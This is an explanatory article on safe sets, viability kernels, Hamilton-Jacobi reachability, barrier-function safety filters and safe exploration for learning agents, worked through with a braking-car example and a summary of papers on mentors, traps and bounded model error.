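# Safe sets for AI agents whose dynamics are only partially known

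## What is a safe set, and what does it guarantee when the dynamics are known?

In control theory, a safe set is a set of states from which some choice of actions can keep a system from ever failing. Engineers compute safe sets for aircraft, cars and robots, and use them to block actions that would lead to failure seconds later. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), by Ames, Coogan and colleagues, traces the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo worked out the conditions under which a system never leaves a given set. From the 1970s, Jean-Pierre Aubin and others developed viability theory, which studies how steering a system can keep it within limits.

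Safe sets are attractive because they offer a proof of safety rather than a test score. If the designer knows the system's dynamics and the controller can see its state, then a system that starts in the safe set and follows the right policy never fails. Most AI agents don't meet these conditions, because their designers learn the dynamics from data and the agents see only part of what matters. But each of these problems affects a particular step of the proof, so it is useful to understand the full proof for the case where both conditions hold.

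### A car and a wall

The *state* x of a system is a list of numbers that is enough to predict the system's future, given what is done to it. An *action* a is what the controller chooses at each moment, and the *dynamics* f give the next state f(x, a). A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *failure set* contains the states that the system must never enter. The margin l(x) is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it, and is usually the signed distance to the set's edge.

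The state of a car driving straight at a wall is two numbers, its distance d from the wall and its speed v. The action is the acceleration, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s². Failure means d < 0, so the margin is l = d, and a car that stops with its bumper just touching the wall counts as safe. At 20 m/s, the car needs v²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If it is only 30 m from the wall at that speed, it has not crashed yet, but the driver cannot prevent the crash, because even under full braking the car reaches the wall at 10 m/s.

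A state outside the failure set is not necessarily safe. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) warn against confusing the two, giving the example of a drone that has hit nothing so far but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The fundamental problem of safety-critical control, according to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), is that an action can break no rule now and still lead to a state from which every path ends in failure.

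When no disturbance acts on the system, the largest safe set is the *viability kernel*, the set of all states from which at least one policy avoids the failure set forever. For the car, it is the set where d ≥ v²/10. No state is safe under every policy, because a driver with a working accelerator can hit the wall from anywhere. Being in the kernel therefore means that a crash is avoidable, but someone must still supply a policy that avoids it.

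Finding some safe set is not hard either. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot in a static environment is safe as long as it never moves, though customers may not want such a robot. They also describe prototype self-driving cars that gave up on merging into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead. In practice, the goal is to find a large safe set, because it leaves the machine room to do its job.

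### Adding a disturbance

A *disturbance* is any influence on the next state that the controller does not choose, such as wind, worn motors, other drivers, or error in the model. The dynamics become f(x, a, w), where w may take any value within stated bounds. Suppose the road is sometimes wet, so that full braking yields anything between 4 and 5 m/s². To be safe, the driver must plan on 4 m/s², which increases the stopping distance from 20 m/s to 50 m. A *robust safe set* is a set of states from which one policy avoids failure whatever values the disturbance takes within its bounds. The largest such set is the *discriminating kernel*, which for this car is the set where d ≥ v²/8. At 20 m/s, a car at 45 m is in the viability kernel of the dry road but outside the discriminating kernel.

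The order of the quantifiers can matter as much as the bounds. Suppose a driver must pass a pedestrian on the left or on the right. If the driver sees the pedestrian step first, then for every step there exists a swerve that misses. If the driver has to commit first, no single swerve misses for every step. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, cautiously treat the disturbance as an opponent who can respond to the controller's present action but not to its future ones. Real wind doesn't respond to the controller, but it could happen to be the worst possible wind for the action just chosen.

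As Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, this cautious approach treats a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the weight of a load, as if it could change from moment to moment. This doesn't shrink the safe set for the braking car, because the worst case is a road that stays wet. For other systems, it can make the set smaller than it physically needs to be.

The same boundary can also be described from the unsafe side, using the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which failure can no longer be avoided. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) defines a state x as belonging to the tube if there is a strategy for the disturbance such that, for every sequence of actions, the system is in the failure set at some moment within the time horizon. This condition is the negation of the definition of safety, so over an unlimited horizon the tube is the complement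 of the largest safe set. The definition includes every moment within the horizon because a test at the final instant alone would pass a drone that had flown through a power line and out the other side.

A tube's shape can reflect how the system moves. Mitchell and colleagues consider two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The tube extends many miles ahead of an aircraft but hardly at all behind it, because aircraft do not fly backwards.

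### Removing states until the kernel is left

The braking car has a formula for its kernel. Most systems have none, and somebody has to compute the set. The basic algorithm is short:

1. Start with K₀, all the states outside the failure set.
2. Remove every state from which no action leads to a state that is still in the set. That is, let Kₙ₊₁ be the states x in Kₙ for which some action a puts f(x, a) in Kₙ.
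3. Repeat until a round removes nothing.

With a disturbance, step 2 keeps a state only if some action leads back into the set for every permitted value of w.

We can run this by hand for the car. Time advances in one-second steps, and the possible speeds are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s. In one second of full braking from 20 m/s, the car travels 17.5 m and slows to 15 m/s. Over the next three seconds it travels 12.5, 7.5 and 2.5 m. The table gives the smallest distance, in metres, still in the set after each round.

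| Speed (m/s) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 17.5 | 30 | 37.5 | 40 |
| 15 | 0 | 12.5 | 20 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fifth round removes nothing, and the last column is exactly v²/10. The car at 30 m and 20 m/s survives two rounds and drops out in the third, since it hits the wall during the third second. A check that looked only one or two steps ahead would have classed it as safe.

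If there are finitely many states, the procedure must stop, because each round either removes at least one state or ends the run. Real systems move through a continuum of states, so we also need to show that the finite computation approaches the true kernel. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993), in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case*, proved convergence in two stages, first replacing continuous motion with discrete steps and then the continuum of states with finite sets. Saint-Pierre (1994), in *Approximation of the viability kernel*, studied the simplest such scheme, in which the next state is the current state plus a permitted velocity multiplied by a short time step.

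### The value function and why it proves safety

The removal algorithm returns a yes or a no for each state. It is often more useful to know by how much a state is safe. The *safety value function* is

V(x) = sup over policies of the minimum over time of l(xₜ),

the smallest margin to failure ever reached from x under the best policy. For the car, V = d − v²/10. At 50 m and 20 m/s the value is 10: brake fully and the car stops ten metres short. At 30 m it is −10. States with V ≥ 0 are safe and states with negative V are doomed.

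The definition quantifies over all policies and all future times, which looks hopeless to compute. What rescues it is that the worst moment of a journey is either now or later. If it is now, the value is l(x). If it is later, the value is whatever the best next state offers. Hence

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over a of V(f(x, a)) }.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the safety Bellman equation, after the analogous equation for rewards. The car at 50 m satisfies it. The present margin is 50, and the best action leads to 32.5 m and 15 m/s, where V = 32.5 − 22.5 = 10. The smaller of 50 and 10 is 10, which is also V at the car's current state.

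The proof of safety for all time is now two lines long. Suppose V(x) ≥ 0. The right-hand side is a minimum of two numbers, so both are at least zero. The first being at least zero means that the system is not in the failure set now. The second means that some action leads to a next state whose value is again at least zero, and the same argument applies there, and so on without end. Nobody has to simulate an infinite future, because a condition on one step at a time covers it. (The argument needs the maximum to be attained, which is automatic for a finite list of actions.)

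The proof requires only that a function never exceed the right-hand side of the equation. The non-negative region of any such function is a safe set, though it may be small. Even an exact solution can be useless, since a constant lower than every value of l satisfies the equation but gives an empty safe set. Starting from V₀ = l and repeatedly applying the right-hand side gives V, the largest solution. For the car at 30 m, the successive values are 30, 12.5, 0, −7.5 and −10. The value turns negative in the third round, the same round in which the removal algorithm removes this state, because the iteration is that algorithm with distances kept.

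With a disturbance, the inner term becomes max over a of min over w of V(f(x, a, w)). In continuous time, the equation becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi partial differential equation, and solving it for V is usually called *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. The boundary V = 0 then needs care. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, found that the 2005 theorem of Mitchell and colleagues needs the further assumption that the velocities available to the disturbance form a convex set, one without gaps. In their counterexample, the disturbance can push left or right at full strength but cannot stay neutral. The controller waits for the disturbance to push to one side, then pushes the same way, and so avoids an obstacle from a state where V = 0 and the theorem predicts a collision. That error is on the cautious side, but a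 related theorem about reaching a target errs in the other direction. Hirsch and colleagues do not think practitioners need to worry. Requiring a slightly positive V avoids the problem.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

A function or set whose checked properties imply safety is a *certificate*. V is one, and often the hardest to get. Nagumo's theorem suggests a cheaper kind. Take a smooth function h that is non-negative on the candidate set and whose slope does not vanish at the edge. The system stays inside exactly when h is not decreasing at the edge. A *control barrier function* extends this condition inwards: at every state there must exist an action for which

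dh/dt ≥ −κ h(x),

with κ a positive rate. So h may fall, but the closer it gets to zero the more slowly it may do so, and it never crosses. (Ames and colleagues allow a general increasing function where this version has κh.)

For the car, h = d − v²/10 works, and the condition limits the acceleration to at most −5 + 5κh/v. With κ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the driver may not accelerate at 60 m from the wall, must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 50 m, and must brake fully at 40 m. A larger κ postpones the intervention and makes it more abrupt.

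Either certificate can drive a *safety filter*, a mechanism that allows a proposed action if it keeps the system in the safe set and replaces it otherwise. The filter built on V checks whether V(f(x, a)) ≥ 0 for a proposed action a. If so, a goes ahead; if not, the filter switches to the fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest next value. Suppose the car is at 50 m and 20 m/s and the driver proposes to coast for a second. Coasting would bring the car to 30 m at the same speed, where V = −10, so the filter brakes instead. Hsu and colleagues call a filter "perfect" if it overrides only actions that would immediately take the system out of the largest safe set, and they prove that such a filter exists. The planner that proposes the actions can then be anything, including a neural network that nobody understands, because the safety argument does not depend on it.

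A switch of this kind intervenes only at the last moment, and then abruptly. If the planner keeps steering towards the edge of the safe set, the filter can switch on and off repeatedly. The barrier version picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, so control is smoother. According to Wang and colleagues, V follows from the problem and gives the largest safe set, whereas a barrier function is any function that passes the test. There is no general recipe for finding one, and the resulting set is often smaller than necessary.

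These guarantees tend to fail when actuator limits are ignored. Ames and colleagues show that a barrier controller also pulls the system back if noise has pushed it outside the set. But their theorem requires the barrier condition to hold outside the set as well, and for the car it does not: at 30 m the formula requires braking at 7.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver. Wang and colleagues demonstrate a worse case on a model vehicle with five state variables on a race track. A standard construction that ignores the limits on acceleration yields a "safe set" containing many states from which the vehicle cannot avoid failure.

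### What the proof takes for granted

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) note in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that classical Hamilton–Jacobi methods assume few state variables, known dynamics and a failure set specified by hand.

For the guarantee to hold, the dynamics must be exact, or their error must stay within a bound that the computation already included. A car at 42 m is inside the kernel computed for a dry road, but on a wet road it crashes. The controller must also receive an accurate measurement of the state. If a range sensor reads five metres too long, a car at 37 m, which can no longer avoid a crash, appears to be at a safe 42 m. The failure set must be right too. If a child is standing in front of the wall, l = d is the wrong margin, and the set computed from it is wrong even if the mathematics is correct. Finally, the computed set must be either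 exact or a *conservative approximation*, which lies wholly inside the true safe set.

Convergence alone does not guarantee the last of these. On a fine enough grid the computed set is close to the true one, but it may err in either direction. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that some viability algorithms could guarantee the direction of their error, while their own method could not. Discrete time steps cause a similar problem, because a system can be safe at every step and fail between steps.

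A safety guarantee only specifies the conditions under which a system will not suffer a given class of failures. Autonomous-driving engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Hsu and colleagues rightly make this point in reply to the objection that such guarantees chase an impossible "absolute safety". One can always widen the conditions, but doing so can leave fewer safe states. If the model lets the disturbance carry the system to any state, it covers everything the system might do, but no state is safe.

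### The cost of a grid

The general way to compute V is to lay a grid over the state space and update the value at each point until the values converge. With N points along each of n dimensions, the grid has Nⁿ points, so each new state variable multiplies the work by N. Wang and colleagues' race-track vehicle has five state variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turn rate), and their grid has about 159 million points. A drone with twelve state variables, at 50 points each, would need more than 10²⁰ points. A finer grid also requires shorter time steps, which adds further computation.

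Faster computers have mostly sped up these computations, with little increase in the number of dimensions they can handle. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues found four or five dimensions slow but feasible, and in 2026 Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) recompute a four-dimensional tube in 16 milliseconds on one graphics processor, fast enough to update it while the robot moves. That time is for a grid with 31 points per dimension; with 51 points, the same problem takes 0.22 seconds. They note that their method reduces only the constants and that computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

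Three methods avoid computing V on the full grid. If the dynamics split into weakly linked parts, one can solve the parts separately, as Bansal and colleagues report doing for quadrotor models with six and ten dimensions. If a good fallback policy is available, one can simulate it forward from the current state and check that it reaches a known refuge without failing on the way. This certifies only what that fallback can achieve. One can also train a neural network to approximate V, which scales to much higher dimensions, but the simple form of the proof no longer applies.

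### World models and latent states

A robot that sees through a camera receives inputs with far too many dimensions for any grid. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels already contains 12,288 numbers, and nobody can write down the dynamics of pixels by hand. Researchers therefore usually learn both the state and the dynamics. An *encoder* maps observations to a *latent state* z, a much shorter list of numbers. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts the effects of actions, usually on this latent state. Tabbara and colleagues use an encoder without a world model. A pretrained network turns camera views, a written safety constraint and the robot's joint readings into 2,048 numbers, which their filter uses to evaluate proposed actions.

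The recurrent state-space model is a common design for a world model. Its latent state combines a deterministic memory with a random component. At each step, the network updates the memory from the previous latent state and the last action, then draws the random component from a probability distribution that depends on the memory. The current observation, when there is one, narrows this distribution. The agent has no observations of the future when it plans, so the model simulates each future step by drawing the random component based on the memory alone.

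One can write the safety equation with the latent state z in place of x, and with learned f and l. For the braking car, z would have to include the speed. A single photograph taken 30 m from the wall looks much the same at 5 m/s, where the car can stop in 2.5 m, as at 20 m/s, where it cannot stop in time. The encoder therefore has to get the speed from earlier observations. If it drops the speed, the two cars get the same z and therefore the same V, even though only one can stop in time.

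## What must be assumed before any guarantee is possible?

If an agent knows nothing about the dynamics f, nobody can guarantee that any state is safe, just as no state is safe when a disturbance can carry the system anywhere. The agent could try to learn f by experiment, but an experiment could itself lead to an unsafe state.

### Two worlds that look the same

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with two actions. Action a earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while action b moves it to a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. Kosoy calls such a state a *trap*. In a second possible world, the effects of a and b are swapped, but the agent sees the same thing in both worlds until it acts. If it picks a with probability p on its first move, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, so the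 risk is at least one half in at least one of them. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence about which world it is in before it acts.

The starting state is in the viability kernel of both worlds, so each world has a safe policy from that state, but no single policy is safe in both. A driver who must commit before seeing which way a pedestrian will step faces the same difficulty.

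Most theory of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) assumes that the agent can't get permanently trapped, either because every state can be reached from every other or because someone resets the agent at regular intervals. Some work instead compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that an agent already in a trap counts as a success by this standard, since all its remaining actions are equally bad.

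Suppose the agent also has a safe default action, waiting, which it knows leaves the state unchanged in both worlds. The starting state is now robustly safe, because an agent that always waits never fails. But such an agent learns nothing about a and b. A default is more useful if it leaves some margin for trying other actions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe two earlier algorithms that learn to satisfy unknown safety constraints. Both start from a policy known to satisfy the constraints by a margin, and both also need periodic resets and a safety cost that the agent can observe. Many machines have no safe default. For example, a car moving at 20 m/s towards a wall cannot keep its state unchanged by waiting.

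### Why an agent that tries everything gets destroyed

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a result that makes it unlikely that a cleverer explorer would do better in a richer environment than Kosoy's. They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, with no resets. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best achievable from its current position. This is a modest standard, since even an agent in a trap can meet it.

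The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the assumption is that the agent's expected discounted reward, scaled to the same range, never approaches 1. Under this assumption, for any event E, with probability 1, either E happens or E becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or ends up unable to destroy itself even if it tried, which they call being incapacitated.

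The proof is a two-worlds argument in which the second world contains a heaven:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only finitely often, although the opportunity keeps coming back.
2. Construct a second environment that copies the true one until the agent tries the plan once more, and from then on pays the maximum reward for ever.
3. The agent never makes that extra attempt, so it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
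4. In the second environment it therefore passes up a heaven again and again, and its value stays below the optimum. This contradicts asymptotic optimality.

So a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable plan infinitely often, provided the opportunity to try it keeps recurring forever. If each attempt at a destructive plan succeeds with probability at least p > 0, the chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − p)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

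"Incapacitated" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. A robot that has permanently walled off the only cliff can no longer fall off it, but seems no worse off. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word does not fit a chess program. They think it does fit an advanced agent in the real world, because such an agent could use so many of its ordinary abilities to destroy itself that losing them all would greatly limit it.

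The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up on eventual optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward under its prior beliefs, may decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In one example from the paper, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With γ = 0.9, a single trial at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed trial at step 100, the probability that the date never comes is at least 102/103, and another trial is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops. This seems sensible, but how safe it is depends on the prior, and an agent with a badly chosen prior could stop too late.

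### Starting from a set of candidate dynamics

Suppose a car has two unlabelled pedals. One brakes at 5 m/s² and the other accelerates at 5 m/s². The driver can press them only fully, and for at least a second at a time. At 20 m/s and 40 m from a wall, the driver faces the two-worlds problem: only one pedal prevents a crash, and there is no time to find out which. At the same speed but 85 m from the wall, the driver can safely test a pedal. If it is the wrong one, after one second the car has travelled 22.5 m and reached 25 m/s. It then needs 62.5 m to stop, which is exactly the distance left. The test is safe because f is known to be one of two functions, and the effect of a wrong guess is known too.

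*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a general method. In its basic setting, the system has no controls. The learner chooses a starting state, observes the trajectory for T steps, then restarts the system from another state. The learner begins with an *initial uncertainty set* U₀, a set of candidate dynamics that contains the true one. After k trajectories, the set U_k contains only the candidates that would have produced everything observed so far. A starting state is safe to use if every candidate in U_k keeps the system out of the failure set for T steps. Because the true dynamics are fixed, unlike a disturbance that could change at every step, a candidate ruled out by the data stays ruled out. U_k can therefore only shrink as data come in, so the set of safe starting states can only grow.

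One example is small enough to do by hand. The state is a pair of numbers, each of which must stay between 1 and 3. The next state is the current one multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. The matrix's diagonal entries lie between 1 and 2, and its other entries lie between 0 and 1. The true matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1).

At first the only safe starting state is (1, 1), because the largest candidate matrix sends it to (3, 3), exactly at the limit. The true system sends it to (1, 2), so the first row of the true matrix must be (1, 0) and the second must lie between (0, 2) and (1, 1). The state (2, 1) is now safe, because its first number will stay at 2 and its second will land between 2 and 3. The true system sends it to (2, 3), which is possible only if the second row is (1, 1), so two experiments identify the dynamics. A learner that had to choose all its experiments in advance could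 have used only (1, 1) and would never have found the second row.

For linear systems with n state variables, how much one can compute depends on the horizon:

| Horizon | Form of U₀ | Safe starting states | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Polyhedron | Exact, by linear programming | At most n, or a proof that safe learning is impossible |
| 2 steps | Ellipsoid | Exact, by semidefinite programming | n/2, rounded up, for almost all systems |
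| Unlimited | Polyhedron of stable matrices | Conservative approximation | 1, for almost all systems |

Both kinds of programming are efficient forms of optimisation. Ahmadi and colleagues do not expect an exact and tractable method for three or more steps. Over an unlimited horizon, checking whether a given starting state is safe is NP-hard even when the matrix is fully known, so better data would not remove the difficulty. Ahmadi and colleagues also extend some of the results to bounded disturbances, noisy measurements and certain nonlinear systems.

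The exact results are for short horizons, where safety means least because a car that is bound to crash can still be safe for a step or two. One-step learning also assumes that someone can stop the system after each step and reset it to any state the learner chooses. The whole method depends on U₀ containing the true dynamics. If the data rule out every candidate in U₀, the learner knows that U₀ was wrong, but the error could already have allowed a fatal experiment.

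### Asking a mentor

In the two-worlds problem, one question is enough if somebody knows the answer. Kosoy's paper comes from agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor and watches what it does. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and always has at least some fixed probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

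The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the dynamics and the advisor's habits. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent has not ruled out. If so, the action is safe whichever of them is true, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. In the two-worlds example, the agent sees the advisor take a and can discard the world in which a is fatal.

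*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, here the optimal one. Kosoy shows that, for a discount factor γ, total regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4) and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). With γ = 0.9999, about 10,000 steps matter. Ignoring constants, the agent would lose about 1,000 steps' worth of reward and delegate about ten times. But the constants are not small, and they grow faster than the number of hypotheses. The proof also assumes finitely many states.

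An agent in the real world hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, so Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) describe each situation as a point in n-dimensional space. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes, but the agent can ask a mentor for help. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps without catastrophe, minus the agent's. The aim is for total regret to go to zero as T grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking fraction of steps. To carry advice from one situation to another, they assume *local generalisation*: if the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation at distance r, its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step differs from the mentor's by at most L × r, for some constant L.

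Local generalisation alone isn't enough for a guarantee. Plaut and colleagues prove that, with only this assumption, any agent that asks on a vanishing fraction of steps has worst-case regret approaching 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly doesn't survive where the mentor certainly would. A simple example shows why. The line from 0 to 1 is divided into M sections, where M is much larger than the number of questions but much smaller than T, and a coin toss decides which action is right in each. The agent has to guess in most sections because it never asks about them. Each wrong guess lowers its chance of surviving that step by only about L/M, but the number of wrong guesses is proportional to T, so its overall chance of survival is a product like (1 − L/M)^T, which goes to zero.

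The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. Let D be the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied its policies are, and let σ measure how spread out the situations are (a small σ allows them to cluster). The agent proposes an action by giving more weight to policies that have predicted the mentor's answers well. It asks for help if it has no nearby example of the mentor choosing that action, and occasionally at random. The weighting limits how many mistakes it makes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. Regret is then at most of order (DL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T. The number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out a logarithm and a factor for how widely the situations range.

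The 2025 paper covers irreversible dynamics and requires the agent to earn high reward as well as survive. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and follows their own path, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor avoids earns less than the mentor on every later step. Regret and the number of questions are now both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithms. The agent needs no additional mechanism to earn reward. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so its guarantee against catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including those built from the transition probabilities. It therefore visits nearly the same states as the mentor and earns nearly as much.

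These rates are slow in high dimensions. Over a million steps, again leaving out constants, the 2025 bound allows 100,000 questions for n = 2, about 530,000 for n = 10 and about 930,000 for n = 100. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that their agent must measure distances perfectly, see the whole state and know the mentor's policy class. Measuring distances perfectly amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, which nobody can do.

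Kosoy's agent can do better than an advisor who seldom acts optimally, as long as the advisor is never unsafe. The agents in the two later papers are only guaranteed to do about as well as their mentor, whether or not the mentor is safe. Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor. They think it would be better for the mentor just to veto dangerous actions, if the mentor can recognise the danger in time. But people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise one if an agent proposed it.

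### Accepting some failures

If a crash takes only a few hours to repair, the agent can try b and find out. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019) takes this approach and uses no model of the dynamics. It measures the safety of a state by the number of available actions that keep the system in the viability kernel, or by their volume if the actions form a continuum. In its toy example, a spaceship hovers at one of several heights, and gravity is stronger near the ground. At one height, only a single thruster setting can save the ship. One level lower, the ship has not crashed yet, but no setting can save it, so the measure is zero.

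The agent learns the measure by acting. If an action leads to a crash, the agent scores it zero. Otherwise, the score is the agent's current estimate of the measure at the next state. Zeros therefore spread backwards from crashes to the states from which a crash is unavoidable. This is much like the removal algorithm for computing the kernel, except that the agent actually crashes. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that interpolates between samples and estimates its own uncertainty, provides estimates for untried actions. The agent uses an optimistic estimate to score states, so that it doesn't reject good actions too early, and a cautious one to choose actions.

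In simulation, the estimate for a continuous version of the spaceship was close to the truth after 250 samples, with a failure rate of 8%, or about 20 crashes. A simple model of a running robot also had a failure rate of 8%, over 500 samples. Many of the runner's failures were along one edge of the viable region, where the measure changes abruptly, violating the Gaussian process's smoothness assumption. Both systems had just one state variable and one action variable, so Heim and colleagues could check the results by brute force.

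Safety is not guaranteed until the measure has converged. The convergence proof assumes unlimited random sampling and an optimistic starting estimate. Heim and colleagues call these assumptions impractical, and the version they tested is not guaranteed to reach the true measure. They recommend the method where failures are "costly but not critical", as with small legged robots.

### Who pays for each assumption

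| Assumption | Who must supply it | What it costs | When protection starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe default | A designer who knows one safe policy | The agent may learn nothing | At the first step |
| Candidate dynamics | An engineer who can bound what the system might do | A wide set leaves few safe experiments; one that omits the truth voids the guarantee | At the first experiment |
| Mentor | A competent person on call | Many questions in high dimensions | At the first step, but only relative to the mentor |
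| Repairable failures | An owner who can afford crashes and resets | The crashes themselves | After learning, if the estimate has converged |

For a cheap robot in a laboratory, accepting some crashes is probably the best choice, since it requires the least prior knowledge. That doesn't work for surgery, where a mentor makes more sense because a surgeon is already in the room. Designers can also combine the assumptions, such as by having a mentor supervise while the data narrow the set of candidates. Only the candidate set lets the agent learn with an absolute guarantee from the start and without anyone on call. But such a set is hard to specify for a complicated machine, and engineers often build it around a learned model by adding a bound ε on the model's error.

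## How is a safe set kept valid when the model's error is bounded?

Suppose an engineer fits a model f to data. The real next state is f(x, a) + d, where d is the model's error. The engineer doesn't know d, but knows a set D(x) that contains it in state x. The error can then be treated as a disturbance, like wind or a wet road, so the algorithm for robust safe sets still applies.

### Model error as a disturbance

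In each round, the removal algorithm now keeps a state x of the current set Kₙ only if some action a puts f(x, a) + d back in Kₙ for every d in D(x). The value function changes in the same way:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over a of min over d in D(x) of V(f(x, a) + d) }.

If D(x) contains the real error in every state, the set left at the end lies inside the true safe set, since an action that works for every value d in D(x) also works for the real error. Enlarging D can only shrink the set, because an action then has to work for more values of d in every round.

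For the braking car, suppose the model's value for full braking is 5 m/s² and the true value is within ε of that. In the worst case, the car brakes at 5 − ε m/s² and needs v²/(2(5 − ε)) metres to stop from speed v.

| Error bound ε (m/s²) | Range of full braking (m/s²) | Distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 5 | 40 m |
| 1 | 4 to 6 | 50 m |
| 2 | 3 to 7 | 66.7 m |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 200 m |
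| 6 | −1 to 11 | no distance is enough |

In the last row, the error can push the car forwards harder than the brakes hold it back. If this is also true of a parked car, no state is safe and the set is empty. It doesn't help that the brakes might be better than expected, because the controller has to plan for the worst case.

An engineer who wants a large safe set will be tempted to choose a small D. Suppose the engineer assumes braking of 4 to 6 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 3. A car that starts braking 50 m from the wall, at the edge of the computed set, hits the wall at 10 m/s. The safety proof is correct, but it assumes braking of at least 4 m/s², so it doesn't apply to this car.

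### Learning the bound from data

A single bound for all states has to be wide enough for the worst of them. A quadrotor's model might be accurate in the middle of a room and poor near the floor, where the rotors' own downdraught disturbs the flight. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues (2014), in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, therefore let D vary from state to state and learn it from flight data. They subtract the acceleration that the model predicts from the acceleration they measure, and fit a Gaussian process to the differences. For each state, this gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and the bound is

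D(x) = [μ(x) − mσ(x), μ(x) + mσ(x)].

If the assumptions of the Gaussian process hold, the error in a given state lies within this interval with probability 95.5% for m = 2 and 99.7% for m = 3. The bound is tight near states where the vehicle has already flown, because σ is small close to past data. Far from any data, σ returns to its initial value and the bound is loose.

The vehicle can't recompute D and V after every measurement. Computing V on a grid is slow, and the time needed to fit the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points. Between updates, the vehicle relies on an old bound that may be wrong.

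The bound D only has to be right at the edge of the safe set, because a system that moves continuously can only leave a set by crossing its edge. For any c ≥ 0, the states with V ≥ c also form a robust safe set. The vehicle can therefore stay safe if D is right all along one contour V = c, where c is between zero and the value of V at the vehicle's current state.

Suppose the car's braking bound of 4 to 6 m/s² holds except on the last five metres before the wall, where oil makes the brakes useless. The computed value is V = d − v²/8, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the car's speed. A car that starts braking at V = 0 and decelerates at only 4 m/s² reaches the oil at 6.3 m/s and slides into the wall. A car that keeps V at 10 or more stays at least ten metres from the wall, so it never reaches the oil.

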